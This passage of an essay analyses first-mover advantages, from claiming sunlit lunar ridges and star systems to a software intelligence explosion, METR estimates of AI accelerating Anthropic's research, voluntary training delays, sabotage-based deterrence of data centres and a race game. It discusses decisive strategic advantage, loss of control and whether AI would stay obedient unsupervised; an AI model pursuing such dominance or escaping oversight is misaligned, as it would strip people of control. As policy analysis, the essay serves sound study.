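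The essay puts the chance that someone could hide such a project, for example by presenting it as asteroid mining, at about one in five. Even that seems high. As one reader pointed out, most of the technology doesn't exist, and the effort to develop it quickly would be larger than the Apollo programme and hard to hide. Another reader argued that owners with self-replicating machines would know how much they would lose by waiting a year, so none of them would wait.

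That second objection holds only if all the owners are free to start, and an owner could have the machines but no rockets. If industry doubles every year, a three-year lead in launching would give the leader eight times as much industry as its rival, or 89% of their combined total. The case for a winner-takes-all race is therefore strongest if doubling is fast and one party controls access to space.

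### Rivals who see it coming

Other countries might refuse to let a leader take everything, because they would expect it to dominate them afterwards. If they could threaten its launch sites or territory, they might get a proportional division. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by credibly promising not to infringe on their sovereignty.

Such a promise would protect the others' territory without giving them any of the Sun's energy. They might accept it anyway if fighting looked worse, but they would have to trust a party that was about to become millions of times more powerful. They would be safer insisting on a share of the resources while they could still interfere.

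A leader could also try to leave Earth first and block others from following, for example by filling the orbits around Earth with sand or ball bearings. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that this probably wouldn't work. The debris could ruin the most useful orbits, but flying through them would still be practical except under extreme assumptions. Late movers could add shielding to their rockets, and the attacker would have only a short time to launch the debris before others stopped it. Forethought leaves open whether another way of blocking launches would work better.

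Holding a part of the Solar System may be harder than reaching it. A late mover could build solar collectors closer to the Sun and take the light before it reached the first mover's swarm. The first mover could move its collectors inward too, but heat limits how close they can get. This contest favours whoever has the most heat-resistant design, which could well be the party that started later with better technology.

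Other star systems may be easier to defend, because attackers have to cross enormous distances. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers what would happen if defence took far fewer resources than attack. Whoever first held each star system could then keep it indefinitely, so the original distribution would largely determine the final one. If governments auctioned the stars, the original distribution would also largely determine the final one, but it would favour the richest bidders at the time.

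### The sunlit ridges of the Moon

The nearest scarce land in space is at the Moon's poles. The Moon's axis is tilted by only 1.54 degrees, compared with Earth's 23.5, so the Sun stays close to the horizon at the poles. Some ridges get sunlight almost all the time, while the floors of some deep craters never get any and may hold ice. A base next to both would have steady solar power and, if the ice is there, water that it could also split into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. The American-led Artemis programme and a Chinese and Russian project both plan bases near the south pole.

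The Moon's sunlit ridges are far scarcer than its permanently dark craters. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) puts the ridges' total area at about one square kilometre of the Moon's 38 million. The craters cover about 0.1% of the surface, or roughly 38,000 square kilometres. Near the south pole, the areas that get sunlight more than 70% of the time measure only a few hundred square metres each.

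Taller equipment makes the shortage less severe. Ten metres above the ground, there is a strip of 200 by 500 metres near the south pole that is in sunlight more than 90% of the time. Because the Sun is so low, solar panels there would have to stand upright. A wall of panels 500 metres long and 10 metres high that turned 30% of the light into electricity would produce about

500 m × 10 m × 1,361 W/m² × 0.3 ≈ 2 megawatts

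when it faced the Sun. Colossus 2 uses more than 400 times as much. The strip would be very useful to a first base, but like the gorge with a fixed output, it can't make its holder much richer by itself. A late mover could also use a nuclear reactor, which works just as well in the dark. The ridge's holder would gain a lasting advantage only if the head start let it build an industry that no longer needed the ridge.

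### How a telescope could occupy a ridge

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by using it or by occupying it. Elvis and colleagues describe how a country could nevertheless keep a ridge to itself:

1. The country lays a wire about 100 metres long along the ridge, as a radio telescope for watching the Sun without interruption. This has real scientific value, because the wire can pick up long radio waves that Earth's atmosphere blocks.
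2. The treaty's Article XII requires countries to open their lunar equipment to visitors from other countries, but visitors have to give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations.
3. Any machine that came near the wire would cause electrical interference or disturb its supports, so nobody could visit without interfering.
4. The country never claims to own the ridge. It only asks others to respect its experiment.

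Another country could ask for consultations under Article IX if it expected harmful interference with its plans. But Elvis and colleagues note that the treaty has no procedure for resolving the dispute. The country with the telescope could then trade access to the ridge for concessions elsewhere. Elvis and colleagues thought this would be feasible within years rather than decades.

A court might well reject such an obvious trick. Honest uses are a more serious problem, because any working power station on the ridge would also occupy it.

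### Owning the ice but not the crater

In 2015 the United States passed a law that supports its citizens' right to recover space resources commercially but doesn't claim to own or have sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law on space resources in 2017. An American executive order of April 2020 went further and rejected the view that space is a global commons (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*). That October the United States and its partners announced the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that treat mining in space as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty.

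Under this approach, a company may own the ice it digs up but not the crater, much as fishers own their catch but not the sea. But ice doesn't replenish itself as fish do, so a company that digs up the whole deposit ends up owning everything that made the crater valuable.

The Accords also provide for *safety zones*, areas around an operation where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The zones are supposed to be temporary and reasonable in size, and not to prevent free access. But a landing rocket can blast dust and stones at nearby equipment, so an operator has a good reason to keep others well away. A circular zone with a radius of only 270 metres could cover the entire sunlit strip near the south pole, and "temporary" could mean for as long as the base operates. Orbital Estimate's podcast episode *The Moon Without Ownership* also predicts that safety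 zones, relay networks and other infrastructure will shape access to the Moon without anyone annexing it.

The United Nations set up a working group on space resources in 2021. Before that, some delegations had argued that existing law was sufficient and that new rules could hinder innovation. A government may also be reluctant to restrain a company it needs. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares dominant space companies with the chartered companies of earlier centuries and argues that states that depend on such a company tend to reform its governance only after a crisis.

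Sunlight is even less regulated than ice. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests restrictions that would take effect only when they mattered, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. It also notes that the people who would have to negotiate such rules don't discuss large-scale expansion seriously, presumably because they think it very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That might make agreement easier, because nobody yet knows who would lose by it. But if the space economy doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of Earth's to larger than Earth's in seven months, leaving very little time to enforce a rule against its owner.

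### Why waiting can be cheap for everyone and expensive for one

Christiano thinks that little of the reachable universe would be lost in a delay of a few decades. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but this takes billions of years. If one part in a billion were lost each year, waiting 30 years would lose 30 parts in a billion.

This is a good argument for everyone to wait, but it is about the total resources available, not who gets them. If two owners both wait 30 years, each loses almost nothing. If only one waits, the other may reach nearly every star first, and could keep them if defending them takes few resources. A cautious owner therefore needs either an agreement that others will keep or the power to stop them from going first.

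Using more energy on the journey can't easily make up for a late start. On a journey of 1,000 light years, a spacecraft travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about nine years before one travelling at 99%, but needs about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy. A rival who left ten years earlier at the lower speed would still get there first.

### Do owners who reflect fall behind?

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose to others even if AI did what its owners wanted. His most worrying example is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An owner with these values might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% sooner. An owner who wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would rather turn those resources into paperclips, so others could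 agree with them not to race. They couldn't make that agreement with a locust-like owner, who wouldn't mind the waste.

A simple model from an online discussion helps to show the difference. Owners A and B each have half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They burn amounts a and b of what they have, and divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

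The table adds a case where B is a locust.

| | A burns | B burns | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree not to race | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They race, and both value what they have left | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B is a locust and burns everything it has | 0.50 × 0.41 ≈ 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

In the last row, A makes the best possible reply and still gets only 29% of the second galaxy. A understands B's strategy perfectly and could copy it, but copying would destroy the resources A wanted to use.

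The model assumes that burning more always wins more, which may be false. No spacecraft today comes near the speed of light, but Forethought thinks that small ones could travel at almost that speed once AI has greatly advanced technology. It estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send them to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. In that case, a locust would gain little from burning more. Carlsmith himself acknowledged that it is a little unfair to choose the value system that good values have to beat.

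Impatience could then matter more than waste. Carlsmith lists the possibility that less reflective or less cautious agents have an advantage, and a commenter on his talk applied this to a race to launch space probes. An owner who spent 20 years deciding how to use the universe before launching probes would reach each destination 20 years later than if it had launched them immediately.

But an owner who wants time to think about goals could still launch as early as anyone else. Christiano's idea of flexible influence is to gather resources first and choose how to use them later. The spacecraft that Forethought describes could build radio telescopes at their destinations and wait for further instructions.

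The owners who lose time are those who doubt whether they should expand at all, who want everyone's consent first, or who want to be sure that machines they can't recall will keep following their instructions. The last group has less to worry about if AI reliably obeys its owner, though the AI would have to stay obedient for thousands of years without supervision. The other two groups are still at a disadvantage, because settling before they had resolved their doubts or obtained consent would defeat their purpose.

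Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. By that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, since they could take over everything only if attack were easier. This is reassuring for an owner who already holds some stars, but it doesn't help a cautious owner who is still deciding whether to leave, because easy defence protects whoever arrives first, including a locust.

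## A head start in AI that improves AI

A cautious owner who starts late in space may find the best resources already taken. Starting late in AI research could be worse, because a better AI system can help build the next one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three steps:

1. A better AI model can do more research work, and do it better.
2. More research work adds up to more total research effort, as long as the researchers have enough chips for their experiments.
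3. More research effort produces a better model.

A *software intelligence explosion* happens if this loop accelerates progress even when the laboratory gets no more chips. Building factories for new chips takes years, but better software can run on existing chips immediately.

Software already contributes more than half of the progress in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms make that computing power three times as effective each year, and improvements after the main training add roughly another factor of three, for a combined software gain of about ninefold a year.

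### When each improvement brings the next one sooner

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. But the next improvement is usually harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is r > 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

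2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling that takes three months. The last column compares the leader with a follower who repeats all its work exactly three months later.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's after its tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 months | 9.8 months | 43 months | 1.04 times |
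| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months | 6 times |
| 2 | 3 months | 0.75 months | 0.13 months | 108 times |

The follower is three months behind in every row. If r is 0.7, this delay soon makes little difference. If r is 2, the leader's software is 108 times as efficient as the follower's within ten months. Technology could become self-reinforcing in this way, as in most of Sytsma's runs with a 100-fold gap.

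Nobody knows r precisely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and assumed that r falls as software approaches its physical limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

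### Do experiments hold it back?

The main objection is to the second step of the loop. Researchers test most ideas by training a model, which takes chips. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each would get a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. In the strictest version of this objection, researchers and chips are needed in fixed proportion, so having more of one is useless without more of the other.

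In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI laboratories to test whether research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, it could do so easily. In another, which accounted for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest models, it could hardly do so at all. The answer therefore depends on whether smaller experiments are an adequate substitute for experiments at that scale.

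Davidson thinks recent evidence rules out the strictest version. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, apparently because AI is doing more of the research, even though the company's computing power has not grown correspondingly faster. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will slow progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs than a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can carry out.

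A doubling in research speed is only weak evidence that experiments won't later hold research back. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. Even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly, research would only double in speed, because the experiments would take as long as before. A fourfold speed-up would be much better evidence that experiments are not a serious obstacle.

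### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

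METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the earlier rate:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

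Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, and that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

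The speed-up also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Progress had already accelerated when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have benefited as much. METR found a similar weakness in more recent models. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose what to study, their judgment could limit how quickly AI improves AI, even if chips don't.

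There are signs that the loop is getting stronger, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That would leave a late mover little time to prepare, but the forecast depends on AI soon learning the parts of research it is still bad at.

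### What six months is worth

One measure of an AI model's ability is its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

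If a late mover is six months behind, as Chinese models have roughly been, the leader's time horizon is

2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

times as long. When the leader can do 27-hour tasks, the late mover can do tasks of about eight and a half hours.

Now suppose the leader uses its AI to speed up research so much that the AI's time horizon doubles every 1.8 months. The effect on the gap depends on whether the late mover speeds up too.

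| Who speeds up | Gap now | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Both, immediately | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| The leader now, the late mover 6 months later | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| Only the leader | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |

After six months of speeding up alone, the leader can do tasks that take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The late mover can do 27-hour tasks, so it is still exactly six months behind. In the third row, the late mover then copies the speed-up too, so it stays six months behind and the leader's tasks stay 10 times as long.

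These figures are fairly robust to errors in METR's measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A change that small would put the starting gap between about 2.9 and 3.6. The gap is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

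AI may also be improving more slowly at real research than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Exaggerating every model's horizon equally wouldn't change the ratio between leader and follower, but Naam also finds that horizons on real work are growing more slowly. If they doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a leader six months ahead would have a horizon only 1.8 times as long as the follower's.

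### If progress levels off

Suppose the leader speeds up alone for six months, reaches a tenfold gap, and then finds that its software has almost stopped improving. A late mover whose horizon still doubles every 3.6 months would catch up in

3.6 × log₂(10) ≈ 12 months,

or in six months if it had sped up too. It could still be worse off afterwards. During those 12 months, the leader might use its better AI to buy up chip supplies, build factories that make more factories, or claim the sunlight and materials beyond Earth. When the late mover's AI becomes equally good, it can copy the way the leader got these things, but it can't get the same ones.

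Davidson thought that late movers could still catch up at this stage, but Kokotajlo expected fast software progress and fast industrial growth to overlap. He thought a leader with a six-month head start could have more than half of the world's useful output by the time its rivals' AI was almost as good. They disagree mostly about how quickly robots can build more robots, which nobody has yet been able to test.

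### Could a few months be decisive?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the speed of the transition to very capable AI would largely determine whether one project gained a decisive strategic advantage. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any other began. If it took decades, several projects would have time to go through it at the same time. He thought either outcome was possible if it took months or years.

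In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual transition could produce a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead of fixed length matters more when progress is faster. He later gave an example in his comments on Davidson's post. Over the past century, an army with weapons 20 years more advanced than its enemy's would have had a large advantage, perhaps enough for a small country to defeat a big one. If AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would be worth

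0.5 × 100 = 50 years

of ordinary progress.

The example compares armies that have already built their weapons. An owner whose AI designed weapons 50 years ahead of everyone else's would still need mines, factories and time to build them. The United States had hardly any bombs for most of its atomic monopoly. Kokotajlo thinks AI could overcome these limits too. He gave a chance of more than 5% but less than 50% that a leader's AI would design and build tiny self-replicating machines in under three months, with help from laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

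The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single project is likely to get far ahead of the others. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in different places, and that others copy or buy most of them, so an innovator rarely outgrows the rest of the world. He expected AI to improve in much the same way, with developers gaining more from trading with one another than from working alone.

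The evidence so far fits Hanson's view better. OpenAI's competitors followed its first reasoning model with their own within months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But this happened while people did most of the research and companies sold access to most of their best models. Hanson's argument depends on improvements continuing to spread once AI does the research.

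### Who leaks when AI does the research?

Kokotajlo expects leaks to become much rarer. Today, thousands of people know something useful about how their company trains its models, and any of them could talk to a friend, take a job elsewhere or work for a foreign government. If AI did all the research, no employee would need to know the details. A foreign government can't place a human spy in a team of AI systems, and Kokotajlo thinks a company could prevent leaks by its AI much more easily than leaks by a whole industry's employees. He also expects a leader with better AI to be much harder to hack.

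Obedient AI strengthens this argument because it won't sell its owner's secrets or leave for a better job, though the owner may still sell them. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspected that they had never been the main way AI knowledge spread. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI sold its first reasoning model and published information about it. Automation doesn't remove the commercial reasons for doing this.

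Automating AI research also makes theft more rewarding. A spy who recruits one engineer today gets part of what a company knows, but copying the parameters of an automated research system would give a thief something close to the whole research staff. A late mover that stole them would be level with the leader on the day of the theft, and could fall behind again only if it had fewer chips or ran the research less well.

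### Two weeks of waiting

A leader could also slow down voluntarily. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

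The delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, because the rest of its research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, losing six weeks would leave a company's horizon about 23% shorter than it would otherwise have been, compared with about 2% for losing three days.

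Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated the effect of applying these waiting periods throughout the transition to much more capable AI.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
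|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week waiting period has more effect when progress is fast. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, its newest model spends about 8% of that time waiting. If it produces one every month, its newest model spends nearly half the time waiting. Researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime, but a loop that needs each model to build the next can repeat at most 26 times a year.

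Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude absurdly short. If Claude reaches a critical level six generations after AI begins to improve itself in earnest, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days. That is little time to solve hard safety problems, but it could use up most of a company's lead over a competitor three months behind. A company acting alone therefore has a strong reason to keep its waits short, and a rule for all American companies would remove much of that reason.

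Such a rule would still leave China as a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. For an owner worried about being left behind, the main advantage of an international agreement is that it could slow the leader without requiring it to give up its position.

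### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree might threaten one another instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state tried to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. No state would make the attempt, because each would expect this response.

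The ability to attack data centres protects late movers that cannot copy the leader, because a state can damage a data centre without knowing how to train the models inside it. Data centres are also large and easy to find, and an attack would destroy chips that take years to replace.

But a rival has to know when to act. Uranium plants and missile tests leave physical traces, whereas a software intelligence explosion could happen inside data centres that look no different from outside. If automation also reduces leaks, rivals may have little warning. A state that is unsure how far the leader has got might attack too late, or attack a project that was never close to dominance. The leader could also keep copies of its model in many places, so that destroying one site would only slow the leader down.

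Sabotage can help the leader too. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson wrote that a company would have a massive advantage if it could keep others from developing equally good AI for years, for example by sabotaging their projects. ASML could no longer refuse that company's terms and wait six months for another customer. Late movers can protect themselves by threatening sabotage only if they can carry it out before the leader becomes able to disable their AI.

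### How belief in a first-mover advantage encourages racing

Owners decide how fast to develop AI partly by guessing what being first is worth. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this choice as a simple game. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is less than 1/2. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal.

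If the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating is worthwhile when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain from its better chance of finishing first. If the other country accelerates, both will incur c anyway, so accelerating is worthwhile whenever A is larger than B.

Suppose x = 0.3, B = 20 and c = 10. The table shows what each country expects to get if both believe A is 100, and if both believe it is 60.

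| What the countries do | Payoffs if A = 100 | Payoffs if A = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go at the normal pace | 60 each | 40 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 38 for the faster, 22 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If A is 100, the countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. If A is 60, a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, which gives it 40 rather than 38. It should still accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Cooperation then depends more on each country trusting the other to hold back than on resisting the temptation to accelerate.

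The countries act on their beliefs about A and B. If both wrongly believe that the first to develop AGI will win nearly everything, they will race and incur the losses that racing brings, even if the loser could have caught up within a year. Anything that makes catching up easier, such as open-weight models or shared access to chips, raises B and weakens the incentive to race. Export controls that keep a late mover behind lower B and strengthen that incentive.

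More obedient AI makes both countries safer but also more likely to race. If A is 60 and better alignment reduces the cost c from 10 to 6, accelerating becomes worthwhile again, because the expected gain of 8 is now larger than c. Some of c would remain even with perfectly obedient AI, since its owners could still use it to start a war.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which countries choose their pace repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away, because each country cares more about the profits it will make in the meantime and can punish the other for cheating. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish cheating. This suggests that countries should make agreements early, although the danger may seem less urgent then.

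The game leaves out much of what matters for late movers. Its two countries are equals, only one of them develops AGI, and going second has no advantage. A country already six months ahead might keep a good chance of winning at the normal pace, while its rival might have almost no chance unless it accelerated. The late mover would then have the stronger reason to race.

Each country also has to be able to check that the other is keeping its promise. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company with roughly the same access as employees. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic suggest that such a team can measure how fast a company is progressing, but Anthropic was able to remove most of the key evidence before publication. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an estimate without the evidence needed to check it, and Anthropic would have even less reason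 to share that evidence with the Chinese government.
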